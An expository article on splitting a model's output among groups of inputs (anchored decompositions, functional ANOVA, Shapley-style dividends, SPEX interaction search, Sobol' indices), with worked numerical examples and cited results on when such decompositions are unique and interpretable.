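# Splitting a model's output among groups of inputs: when the decomposition is unique and when it is interpretable

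## How a model's output can be split among groups of inputs

A machine learning model computes an output from several inputs, also called features, such as the columns of a table, the pixels of an image or the tokens of a text. Attribution assigns shares of that output to the inputs. In an example from AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026), a language model proposes a diagnosis, and an attribution identifies the symptoms that led to it. Scores for single inputs are not always enough. In another of AIhub's examples, a double negative changes the sentiment of a sentence through the combination of two words, which a score for either word alone does not capture.

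Functional decomposition extends attribution to groups of inputs. It writes the model as a sum of simpler functions, some depending on one input, some on two, and so on. Hoeffding introduced a decomposition of this kind for independent random variables in 1948, and Stone and Hooker later generalized it to dependent ones (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*). Game theorists studied a closely related problem, how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) combine the two traditions in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, because users have little guidance in choosing among the many explanation methods now available.

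### Components, main effects and interactions

Let f be a model with d inputs x1, …, xd. For a group S of inputs, write x_S for the values of the inputs in S. A decomposition of f is a set of functions f_S, one for each group, such that

f(x) = Σ_S f_S(x_S)

where S runs over every subset of the inputs, including the empty set and the full set. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, impose two requirements. The functions must add up to the model at every point, and f_S must not change when an input outside S changes. For two inputs the sum has four terms:

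f(x1, x2) = f_∅ + f_1(x1) + f_2(x2) + f_12(x1, x2)

Each term is a component. The component of the empty group, f_∅, is a constant called the intercept. The component of a single input is its main effect, and the component of two or more inputs is an interaction. The order of a component is the number of inputs in its group, so f_12 has order 2.

A model with d inputs has 2^d components, one for each possible group of inputs, because each input is either in a group or out of it. A model with 10 inputs therefore has 1,024 components: the intercept, 10 main effects, 45 pairs, 120 triples and 848 components of order four or higher. With 700 inputs, there are roughly 245,000 pairs alone, as Park, Kim and Kim (2026) note in *SCAN*, a paper on neural networks built as sums of components. For this reason, most explanations include only low-order components. An order-2 explanation, for example, stops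 at pairs. Components of three or more inputs are also hard to draw and interpret, according to Molnar's textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition*.

### One model, many decompositions

The two requirements leave a lot open. Park and colleagues show this with one line of algebra:

x1 + x2 + x1x2 = −x1 + x2 + x1(x2 + 2)

Multiplying out the last term gives x1x2 + 2x1, and adding the 2x1 to −x1 gives x1, so the two sides are the same function. But the main effect of x1 is x1 on the left and −x1 on the right, so a reader would conclude from the left side that raising x1 raises the output, and from the right side that it lowers the output. The sides differ only because 2x1 has moved from the main effect into the interaction. The definition allows this because a function of x1 alone also counts as a function of x1 and x2. Any other function of x1 could be moved in the same way, so this model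 has infinitely many decompositions.

The sign is not the only thing that can change. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, work with a whole family of rewritings. For the function above, any two numbers α and β give a valid one:

−αβ + (1 + β)x1 + (1 + α)x2 + (x1 − α)(x2 − β)

Setting α = 0 and β = −2 recovers the sign change. Setting both to −1 removes the main effects and leaves only the interaction (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) and the constant −1. If x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables, the interaction accounts for a third of the output's variance in the original form and all of it in this one.

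Which form of the function in the first equation describes it best depends on the values x2 usually takes. The function's slope in x1 is 1 + x2, which is positive when x2 is above −1 and negative when it is below. The main effect x1, on the left-hand side, has the correct slope at x2 = 0, and the main effect −x1, in the second form, has the correct slope at x2 = −2. If most real cases have x2 near −2, the second form describes them better. Reading components off a formula can mislead in simpler cases too. The formula x1 · x2 has no separate term for x1, yet raising x1 always raises the output when both inputs are positive. *Functional Decomposition* uses this case to question whether x1 really has no effect of its own.

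The extreme case is the trivial decomposition, which puts the whole model into the component of the largest group and sets every other component to zero. It works for any model, so a decomposition always exists, but it doesn't show how the inputs combine. The largest group's component can also compensate for arbitrary choices in the other components. *Functional Decomposition* gives a deliberately silly example with three inputs, in which the main effect of x1 is 2x1 plus the number of shoes the reader owns. The three-way interaction offsets the discrepancy, so the sum still equals the model.

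All decompositions of a function share some properties. For a function f of two inputs, constants and main effects cancel in the expression f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0). For x1 + x2 + x1x2, this expression equals 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, so every decomposition of this function must include an interaction. Decompositions can still differ in how much else the interaction contains.

### Removal rules and inclusion–exclusion

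Picking out one decomposition requires a further rule. Most proposals base this rule on what the model's output would be if some of the inputs were absent. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found this idea in 26 existing explanation methods, including several of the most popular.

An ordinary trained model cannot run with an input missing, so some methods substitute a neutral value, such as a gray patch over part of an image. Others average the model's output over many possible values of the missing input, and still others train a separate model without that input. A removal rule is any such way of evaluating a model with some inputs treated as absent. Gevaert and Saeys require only that the result not depend on the removed inputs and that removing nothing leave the model unchanged.

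For a fixed removal rule and input point x, let v(T) be the model's output when only the inputs in the group T are present. This equals f(x) when all inputs are present and a constant, v(∅), when none are. The function v is called a game, a term from cooperative game theory, where T is a team of players and v(T) is the amount the team earns.

The component of a group S is then v(S) minus the components of all the smaller groups inside S. In other words, keep only the inputs in S and subtract whatever its subgroups already account for. Applying this repeatedly, starting from the empty group, gives the inclusion–exclusion formula:

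f_S(x_S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, so the sign alternates with the size of T. Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2009), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, derived an explicit formula of this type for a broad class of decompositions. For two inputs it comes to four lines:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| f_∅ | v(∅) |
| f_1 | v({1}) − v(∅) |
| f_2 | v({2}) − v(∅) |
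| f_12 | v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅) |

The last line adds v(∅) back once because v({1}) and v({2}) both include this starting value, so subtracting both removes it twice. When we add the four lines, everything cancels except v({1,2}), which is f(x).

A three-player game, which Gevaert and Saeys use for another purpose, illustrates the calculation for larger groups. The empty team earns 0. Players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 4 alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 3, players 1 and 3 earn 5, players 2 and 3 earn 7, and all three earn 8. The pair of 1 and 2 gets 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, the pair of 1 and 3 gets 5 − 1 − 4 = 0, and the pair of 2 and 3 gets 7 − 2 − 4 = 1. For the full team, the formula gives 8 − 3 − 5 − 7 + 1 + 2 + 4 − 0 = 0. The total of 8 splits into 1, 2 and 4 for the individuals and 1 for the cooperation of players 2 and 3. Game theorists call these amounts dividends, where a group's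 dividend is what it adds beyond all its smaller subgroups. Fumagalli and colleagues show that, when v comes from a model at one input point, a group's dividend equals its component at that point.

The choice of removal rule explains the sign change. Suppose the rule replaces an absent x1 with a fixed number b1 and an absent x2 with b2. For x1 + x2 + x1x2, the formula then gives the first input a main effect of (1 + b2)(x1 − b1). The slope is 1 when b2 = 0 and −1 when b2 = −2, so the sign of x1's effect depends on what we assume when x2 is unknown. More generally, Gevaert and Saeys prove that every decomposition comes from some removal rule.

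### A running example

One small model will serve for comparing the proposals. It has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and its output is f = x1x2. The output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, like a rule that flags a patient only when two symptoms occur together. The four combinations occur with these probabilities:

| | x2 = 1 | x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| x1 = 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

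So x1 equals 1 in 50% of cases and x2 equals 1 in 60%. If the inputs were independent, both would equal 1 in 30% of cases. The true figure is 40%, so they are positively correlated. The average output is also 0.4.

The point to explain is (1,1), where f = 1. Since v({1,2}) = 1 under every removal rule, the intercept, the two main effects and the interaction always sum to 1. The other values of v depend on the rule. For example, v({1}), the output when x1 = 1 and x2 is absent, is 0 if the rule sets an absent x2 to 0. It is 0.6 if the rule averages over all the values of x2 in the population, and 0.8 if it averages only over cases where x1 = 1, because x2 is 1 in four fifths of those. The choice of distribution therefore matters even among rules that average. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026), on models that predict the time until an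 event, also states that the decomposition is unique only once a reference distribution is fixed, and that different distributions lead to different interpretations.

The following sections split this 1 in different ways, and the splits can seem to contradict each other. If we use the formula x1x2 as written, the interaction gets the entire 1 and each input alone gets nothing. But on binary inputs, x1x2 also equals x1 + x2 − (x1 OR x2), where x1 OR x2 is 1 if at least one input is 1. With this formula, each input gets 1 and the interaction gets −1, as if the two inputs partly duplicated each other. Lengerich and colleagues study this function, the logical AND, and show four sets of main effects and interactions that have identical outputs but conflicting interpretations.

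### Two questions about any decomposition

A model's output can be split among groups of inputs in infinitely many ways, so the first question is which extra rule singles out one decomposition, under what conditions on the inputs, and when that guarantee of uniqueness fails. A popular approach is to list properties the decomposition should have, but Gevaert and Saeys cite research in which several methods satisfy the same supposedly defining properties and still contradict one another in practice.

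The second question is which decompositions a person can read and rely on. A decomposition can be unique without meeting this standard. For example, the rule "put everything in the largest group" gives every model exactly one decomposition, but nobody would want it as an explanation.

The choice of decomposition matters most clearly when it changes whether an input appears to raise or lower the output. Rügamer and co-authors propose a decomposition meant to show the direction and strength of the main effects, and name medicine, ecology and insurance as fields that need it. Lengerich and colleagues recall a well-known medical case in which an additive model, a sum of functions of single inputs, linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. A surprising direction like that is a reason to investigate the data. But if a model also has interactions involving asthma, the direction of the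 main effect may depend on how someone chose to write the sum. Lengerich and colleagues found contradictory readings of this kind in models trained on real datasets.

Researchers face the same issue when they study a neural network's internal parts, such as attention heads, instead of its inputs. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris observe in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* that finding two important parts that interact is very different from finding two important parts that do not. The choice of decomposition can affect whether an analysis reports an interaction and how large it is.

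People sometimes also use the components to edit a model. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) proposes reducing discrimination by deleting every component that contains a protected feature, such as gender or ethnicity. The proposal specifies one decomposition, which is necessary because different decompositions can give different edited models. Suppose x2 is the protected feature in x1 + x2 + x1x2. Deleting its components from the first form of the function leaves x1, while deleting them from the second form leaves −x1, so the two edited models rank people in opposite orders.

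## Replacing absent inputs with a fixed baseline

The simplest removal rule gives every absent input a value chosen in advance. Together these values form one reference input z, the baseline, such as a patient with no symptoms or an all-gray image. The game becomes v(T) = f(x_T, z_−T): the inputs in T keep their values from x, and all others take theirs from z. Putting this game into the inclusion–exclusion formula produces the anchored decomposition. For two inputs it looks like this:

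| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| f_∅ | f(z1, z2) |
| f_1(x1) | f(x1, z2) − f(z1, z2) |
| f_2(x2) | f(z1, x2) − f(z1, z2) |
| f_12(x1, x2) | f(x1, x2) − f(x1, z2) − f(z1, x2) + f(z1, z2) |

Computing a component of order k takes 2^k evaluations of the model and no data. *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017) points out that a fixed baseline suits functions with very many inputs, even infinitely many, when each evaluation can change only finitely many of them from a default value.

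### Why the baseline makes the decomposition unique

Each anchored component f_S is zero whenever any input in S equals its baseline value. To see why, suppose S contains input 1 and x1 = z1. The groups T inside S form pairs that differ only in whether they include input 1. Both groups in a pair give the same v, because input 1 has the value z1 either way. Their terms have opposite signs in the formula, so they cancel.

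Only one decomposition has this vanishing property. Let g_S be the components of any decomposition that has it, and set every input outside some group T to its baseline value. All components that contain an outside input vanish, which leaves

f(x_T, z_−T) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} g_S(x_S)

With T empty, the equation gives g_∅ = f(z). With T = {1}, the right-hand side is g_∅ + g_1(x1), and since g_∅ is known, the equation determines g_1. Each larger group adds one unknown component and one equation that determines it. *Learning general sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions* (2018) proves the result for a baseline of zeros.

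The argument doesn't use a data distribution, so it holds for correlated inputs and inputs of any type. But the model must return an output for every mixture of x and z, including mixtures that never occur, such as a record that combines one patient's pregnancy with another patient's sex. The decomposition is still unique, although the outputs for these mixtures may be meaningless.

The anchored decomposition also includes no unnecessary interactions. If f can be written as a sum of components, none of which depends on both x1 and x2, then no component of the anchored decomposition depends on both, whatever the baseline. *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension* (2024) states this for groups of any size.

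### One prediction, three baselines

For the running example, f = x1x2, the anchored decomposition with baseline (z1, z2) is

z1z2 + z2(x1 − z1) + z1(x2 − z2) + (x1 − z1)(x2 − z2)

At the point (1,1), where the output is 1, three baselines give three different explanations:

| Baseline | f_∅ | f_1 | f_2 | f_12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

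The first baseline is a patient with neither symptom. Adding either symptom alone does not raise the flag but adding both does, so the whole 1 is an interaction. The second baseline is a patient who already has symptom 2. Adding symptom 1 raises the flag, so the whole 1 is the effect of symptom 1. The third baseline is identical to the patient we are explaining, so there is no difference to divide between the symptoms and the whole 1 is in the constant term.

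All three rows are correct, but each describes a different comparison. A reader who sees only the second row might wrongly conclude that the model has no interaction. With that baseline, the interaction is x1(x2 − 1), which is zero at (1,1) but −1 at (1,0). No baseline makes the interaction zero at every input, because x1x2 cannot be written as a function of x1 plus a function of x2.

### Masked tokens and gray pixels

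For a table of symptoms, "no symptoms" is a sensible baseline, but text and images have no obvious one. The vanishing property also means that any component containing an input equal to its baseline is zero. With a black baseline, the pixels of a black cat therefore get no credit, even if the model recognizes the cat by its color.

A masked text can also have its own meaning. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" reverses the sentence's meaning, and the model's score changes from positive to negative. Methods that score single words therefore assign positive sentiment to "never".

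*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compares six ways to make a token or image patch absent in one vision-language model: a padding embedding, an average embedding, black patches, gray patches, blurred patches, and attention masking, which stops the model from using the token. The paper favors attention masking because the other methods replace the old signal with a new one, and "black pixels still carry information". Attention masking isn't a baseline in the strict sense, since no reference value replaces the input, but it still defines a game to which inclusion–exclusion applies. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces prompt tokens with the end-of-text token and describes its positive and negative scores as support and opposition "under this reference".

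Diffusion language models learn to fill in masked tokens, so *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats the mask token as a learned representation of "no information at this position". According to the same paper, models that predict text one token at a time have no trained equivalent. But training with masks doesn't guarantee that they are neutral. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports that appending extra mask tokens to the input of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, lowered performance by up to 23 percentage points for the base version and 27 for the version trained to follow instructions. Appending dots instead lowered it by at most 3 and 10 points, respectively. The number of masks can therefore itself affect the output, and an anchored decomposition would assign that effect to the words. The experiment doesn't measure the resulting error in an attribution,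 because it added masks rather than replacing words with them.

Alternatives to a fixed baseline have problems too. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) notes that filling the gap with plausible content from a second model is often complex and can introduce its own artifacts, and that retraining the model on masked inputs takes a lot of compute.

### Dividends reproduce every masked output

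Here, the dividends from the previous section are the anchored components at one point x. The game theorist John Harsanyi defined dividends in 1963, and *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) applies his definition to neural networks using baseline values. The Shapley value, covered in a later section, shares each dividend equally among the group's members.

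The equation in the uniqueness proof sets the model's output with only the inputs in T present equal to the sum of the dividends of all groups inside T. An input with n words has 2^n masked versions, and its 2^n dividends reproduce the model's output on all of them exactly. This is true of any function, including a random one, so an exact match is informative about the network only if a small number of dividends is enough to produce it.

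### Finding a few large interactions in a long text

With 100 words, nobody can query all 2^100 masked versions. Kang and colleagues' algorithm, SPEX, finds the large interactions from a limited number of queries, on the assumption that there are few of them. It does not search for dividends directly. It first finds Fourier coefficients F(S), which rewrite the game as

v(T) = Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| F(S)

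Each group S contributes F(S) when an even number of its members are present and −F(S) when an odd number are. For the running example with baseline (0,0), the coefficients of the empty group, input 1, input 2 and the pair are 1/4, −1/4, −1/4 and 1/4. The same game has only one nonzero dividend. Kang and colleagues nevertheless use the Fourier form because small errors in the model's outputs stay small in the coefficients, whereas calculating dividends can amplify them. An earlier algorithm that searched for dividends failed in practice for this reason.

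SPEX works in four steps:

1. It generates 256 masks from a random binary matrix, queries the model on each, and computes the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. The result is 256 totals, and every coefficient of the full game falls into exactly one of them. If large coefficients are rare, many totals contain only one.
2. It repeats the queries after flipping a fixed set of words in every mask, from present to absent or back. A group's coefficient changes sign if the set contains an odd number of the group's words. Over several such repetitions, the sign changes identify the group. SPEX takes the sets from an error-correcting code, so it can still identify the group when smaller coefficients have corrupted some of the signs.
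3. It does all this with three different matrices. Once it finds a coefficient, it subtracts it from the totals of all three, which can leave another large coefficient alone in its total. The search continues until it finds nothing new.
4. It converts the coefficients into dividends. The dividend of S is (−2)^|S| times the sum of F(T) over all groups T that contain S.

The number of queries grows slowly with input length. It is 21,504 for 12 to 36 inputs and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 inputs. Kang and colleagues tested the result on three tasks: classifying the sentiment of movie reviews, answering questions that require counting or sorting facts in a paragraph (DROP), and answering questions that require combining information from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA). They measured faithfulness as R², the share of the variation in the model's output under random masks that the explanation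 predicts. The comparison method, LIME, fits one effect per input and no interactions.

| Task | Inputs | R², SPEX | R², LIME | Coefficients found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 150 |
| Sentiment | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | 100 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 59 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | 57 |
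| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |

Interactions matter, since SPEX beats LIME in every row. But for long inputs, the few coefficients SPEX finds leave between a quarter and half of the variation unexplained. The rest could be many small interactions, or large ones that the algorithm missed. The scores also describe the model's behavior on texts with about half the words masked, which are very different from the texts people give it.

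Some of the interactions make sense. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. In another test, GPT-4o mini was wrong 92% of the time on a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the famous version of the puzzle.

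Running tens of thousands of queries on a large model takes a lot of compute. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number about tenfold at equal faithfulness. They query the model on random masks, fit boosted decision trees to the outputs, and read the Fourier coefficients off the trees without further queries. For 100 inputs, their settings correspond to about 1,300 to 5,300 queries. On inputs of 60 to 512 words, sentences or image patches, ProxySPEX was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear fit, and about 200 coefficients were enough in the two tasks where they checked. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single scores.

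ProxySPEX relies on a pattern that Butler and colleagues call hierarchy. When a group has a large coefficient, the groups formed by dropping one member usually have large coefficients too. In two tasks, this held for more than 80% of such subgroups. Part of the pattern comes from the Fourier form. In the running example, a single pure interaction produces coefficients of equal size for the pair, each input and the empty group, which fits the pattern perfectly. The finding helps the search, but it doesn't show that the model builds large interactions out of smaller ones.

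*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same research group, does search for dividends. An interaction requiring all of d inputs has one dividend but 2^d Fourier coefficients, so the Fourier form becomes unwieldy for large groups. "Möbius transform" is another name for the calculation of dividends. The algorithm works by elimination, as the three-player game from the previous section shows. The full team earns 8, which is the sum of all dividends. Players 1 and 2 earn 3 without player 3, so the dividends of groups that include player 3 sum to 5. Players 1 and 3 earn 5 and player 1 alone earns 1, so groups with player 3 but not player 2 contribute 4 of that 5, and groups with both contribute 1. The algorithm keeps splitting the groups in this way and drops any set of groups whose dividends sum to zero.

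If s groups of at most d inputs have nonzero dividends, the number of queries grows in proportion to s · d · log(n/d), which is close to the theoretical minimum. The guarantee requires exact outputs and dividends that never cancel to zero within a branch. Erginbas and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations of networks derived from digital circuits and metabolism. Language models are harder because their many tiny effects would keep most branches from being exactly zero.

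### Does sparsity survive a change of baseline?

All these algorithms depend on sparsity, the claim that a trained network's output comes from a small number of interactions. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) made this claim for dividends with baseline values. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) provide the broadest recent evidence in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They chose 9 or 10 words, image patches or object parts per input and ran image classifiers, language models and a 3D-shape classifier with every combination of these masked. Depending on the model, 10 to 79 interactions had a noticeable effect on average, out of about 2,000 possible ones in most models. The 100 largest predicted the masked outputs with an R² of 0.997.

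Zhang and colleagues' method favors this result to some extent. It uses two kinds of interaction: AND interactions, which need every member of the group present, and OR interactions, which need at least one. With 10 inputs, this gives 2,048 coefficients for 1,024 masked outputs, so infinitely many combinations fit, and the fitting procedure picks one with the smallest total size. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), an earlier paper that extracted interactions in a similar way, found them sparser than ordinary dividends. But the interactions also recur across inputs, which the fitting procedure does not ensure. In a model that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, a list of 100 frequent interactions covered 83% of the noticeable ones in a typical image.

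The baseline stays fixed in all of this work, but changing it can change the number of components even when the model stays the same. In the running example, the anchored decomposition of x1x2 has one nonzero component with baseline (0,0), two with (0,1), namely x1 and x1(x2 − 1), and four with (1,1). Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove the general version in *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values*. A product of terms of the form (x_j − δ_j) has a single component when the baseline is δ, but can have up to 2^m components when m of the baseline values differ from δ. Changing all ten baseline values can therefore turn one ten-way interaction into as many as 1,024 components.

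The choice of baseline also changes the sizes of the terms. In Ren and colleagues' example, the function (x1 − 2)(x2 − 3) equals 1 at the point (3,4). With baseline (2,3), the explanation is a single interaction of 1. With baseline (1,1), it consists of a constant of 2, main effects of −4 and −3, and an interaction of 6.

Ren and colleagues then measured how well common baselines remove interactions from real images. They masked random parts of 20 handwritten digits and 20 small photographs, and compared the total size of the interactions after masking with the total before, correcting for noise. A perfect baseline would score close to 0.

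| Baseline | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values predicted from the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

A baseline of zero (black) left the digits with more interaction than they had before masking. The mean value worked fairly well for digits but worst of all for photographs, so no standard baseline was reliable. The learned baseline scored best, but Ren and colleagues trained it to make the explanation sparse. They justify this by Occam's razor, arguing that the simplest explanation probably reflects the model's real logic. But anyone who picks a baseline for its sparsity can no longer use that sparsity as evidence about the network.

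Mathematical proofs of sparsity have the same limit. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reviews the conditions they require, one of which is that the model's average confidence rises as more inputs become visible. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) restates the conditions and reports sparse interactions on samples of 20 prompts per setting. But confidence under masking depends on the baseline. If the baseline contains strong evidence for the answer, confidence can fall as the real inputs replace it, and the proof no longer applies.

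Fourier coefficients are more stable in one respect, because exchanging "present" and "absent" for any input changes only their signs. A game with few large coefficients therefore still has few. In the running example, there are four coefficients of size 1/4 whichever corner is the baseline, as long as we explain the opposite corner. This stability doesn't extend to changing the mask token, which produces new texts and therefore a new game. SPEX's results for text use the token for an unknown word, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee similar results with another token.

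No baseline is needed when inputs can actually be removed. Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to training data, where each input is one of 50,000 training images and the output is how confidently the trained model classifies a test image. Removing an image means training a model without it, which takes much more computation than substituting a baseline. Their analysis used 300,000 trained models from an earlier study. They found pairs of near-duplicate images that contributed less together than the sum of their separate contributions, and images that helped only in combination.

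## Averaging over independent inputs: functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA compares a patient with a whole population, rather than with the single reference patient that a fixed baseline uses. It treats the inputs as random variables X1, …, Xd, and its removal rule averages the model's output over all the values an absent input can take. ANOVA stands for "analysis of variance", because the method also splits the variance of the output.

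In this section the inputs are independent, so knowing some of them doesn't change the probabilities of the others. The game is v(T) = E[f | X_T], the average output when the inputs in T keep their values and all others vary. Inclusion–exclusion then gives

f_S = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) E[f | X_T]

The constant f_∅ is the average output. The main effect of x1 is the change in that average once we know x1. The interaction of x1 and x2 is the average output given both inputs, minus the constant and the two main effects.

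The formula goes back to a problem in statistics. Hoeffding's *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948) studied quantities that average a function over all groups of m observations in a sample, such as Gini's mean difference, the average gap between two observations. Hoeffding showed that these quantities approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hoeffding decomposition* explains that the decomposition helps because the main effects form a sum of independent terms, to which the central limit theorem applies.

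### The zero-mean condition

Each component f_S, apart from the constant, averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, whatever the values of its other inputs:

E[f_S] over X_i = 0, for every i in S

The modern form of Hoeffding's theorem states that exactly one decomposition meets this condition if the inputs are independent and the output has finite variance. The theorem applies to inputs of any type. *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (2010) uses the decomposition for inputs that take finitely many values, under the name Efron–Stein decomposition.

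To prove uniqueness, let g_S be the components of any decomposition that meets the condition. Hold the inputs in some group T fixed and average over the rest. A component that contains an input outside T disappears, because we can average over that input first. This leaves

E[f | X_T] = Σ_{S ⊆ T} g_S(x_S)

As with a fixed baseline, this determines the components one at a time, starting with g_∅ = E[f] and g_1 = E[f | X1] − E[f] and continuing up to the largest group, so the decomposition is unique.

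We also need to check that the components from the formula meet the condition. For any input i in S, we can pair each group T that lacks i with the group that adds it. Because the inputs are independent, averaging E[f | X_T, X_i] over X_i gives E[f | X_T]. The two terms have opposite signs, so they cancel. If x1 and x2 are correlated, some values of x1 are more likely when x2 is 1, and averaging E[f | X1, X2] over x1 with its overall probabilities no longer gives E[f | X2].

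The two proofs are so similar because both decompositions are cases of one formula, which *On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) presents. Let P_j be an operation that removes x_j from a function, either by fixing it at a baseline value or by averaging over it. For a model with two inputs, the interaction is

(1 − P1)(1 − P2) f = f − P1 f − P2 f + P1P2 f

In both cases, removing an input makes every component that contains it zero. This is the vanishing property when we set the input to its baseline, and the zero-mean condition when we average over it.

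### The running example with independent symptoms

Suppose the two symptoms are as common as before, 50% and 60%, but independent. The average of x1x2 is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Among patients with symptom 1 the average is 0.6, so at x1 = 1 the main effect is 0.3. Among patients with symptom 2 it is 0.5, so the main effect of x2 is 0.2. The interaction is the remainder, 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.2. As functions, the components are

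x1x2 = 0.3 + 0.6(x1 − 0.5) + 0.5(x2 − 0.6) + (x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.6)

and their values for the four kinds of patient are:

| (x1, x2) | Probability | f_∅ | f_1 | f_2 | f_12 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| (0,0) | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Among patients with symptom 1, the interaction is 0.2 for 60% and −0.3 for 40%, so it averages to zero, as the zero-mean condition requires.

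The first row also follows from the anchored decompositions of the previous section. At (1,1), the baseline (0,0) puts the whole 1 into the interaction, (0,1) puts it into the main effect of x1, (1,0) into the main effect of x2, and (1,1) into the constant. If we draw the baseline at random from the population, these four cases have probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, which are the components in the table. The same averaging works for any model with independent inputs, because inclusion–exclusion only adds and subtracts values of v, so averaging the games also averages the components. If a function can be written without an interaction, the anchored decomposition makes that interaction zero for every baseline, so its average, the functional ANOVA interaction, is zero too.

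### Orthogonality and the variance split

Any two different components are orthogonal, meaning their product averages to zero. Since their groups differ, one group contains an input i that the other lacks. If we average the product over X_i first, the component without x_i doesn't change and the other averages to zero, so the product averages to zero.

The variance of the output is the average of (f − f_∅)², the square of the sum of all nonconstant components. Multiplying out gives squares and cross-products, and orthogonality removes the cross-products:

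Var(f) = Σ_{S ≠ ∅} E[f_S²]

In the running example, the output is 1 with probability 0.3, so its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The main effect of x1 contributes 0.6² × 0.25 = 0.09. The main effect of x2 contributes 0.5² × 0.24 = 0.06, and the interaction contributes 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06. These add up to 0.21.

Orthogonality also makes a shortened explanation as accurate as possible. Dropping the interaction leaves 0.6x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.3, which has a mean squared error of 0.06, the smallest possible for any sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2. The same holds at any order. For example, keeping only the components that involve at most two inputs gives the best order-2 approximation for that population, and its mean squared error equals the variance of the omitted components.

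### Sobol' indices

Dividing each contribution by the total variance gives the Sobol' indices. In the running example they are 3/7 for x1, 2/7 for x2 and 2/7 for the interaction. The index of a single input is the fraction of the variance that we remove, on average, by learning that input. Learning x1 lowers the variance from 0.21 to 0.12 on average, a reduction of 3/7.

An input's total index is its first-order index plus the indices of all the interactions it takes part in. It is 5/7 for x1 and 4/7 for x2. A large gap between an input's first-order and total index indicates strong interactions, according to *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021). The total indices here sum to 9/7 because the interaction counts once for each of its inputs. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) also points out this overlap. Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke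 (2018), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, describe the sum of the total indices as the average order of the components, weighted by their variance. A sum of 1 means the model has no interactions.

We can estimate these indices without computing the full decomposition, as *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) notes. To estimate the total index of x1, we draw a random input, redraw only x1, and record the change in the output. Half the average squared change is the variance from all components that contain x1. In the running example, the output changes only if symptom 2 is present (probability 0.6) and the redrawn x1 differs from the old one (probability 0.5). The average squared change is therefore 0.3, and half of that is 0.15, or 5/7 of the total variance of 0.21.

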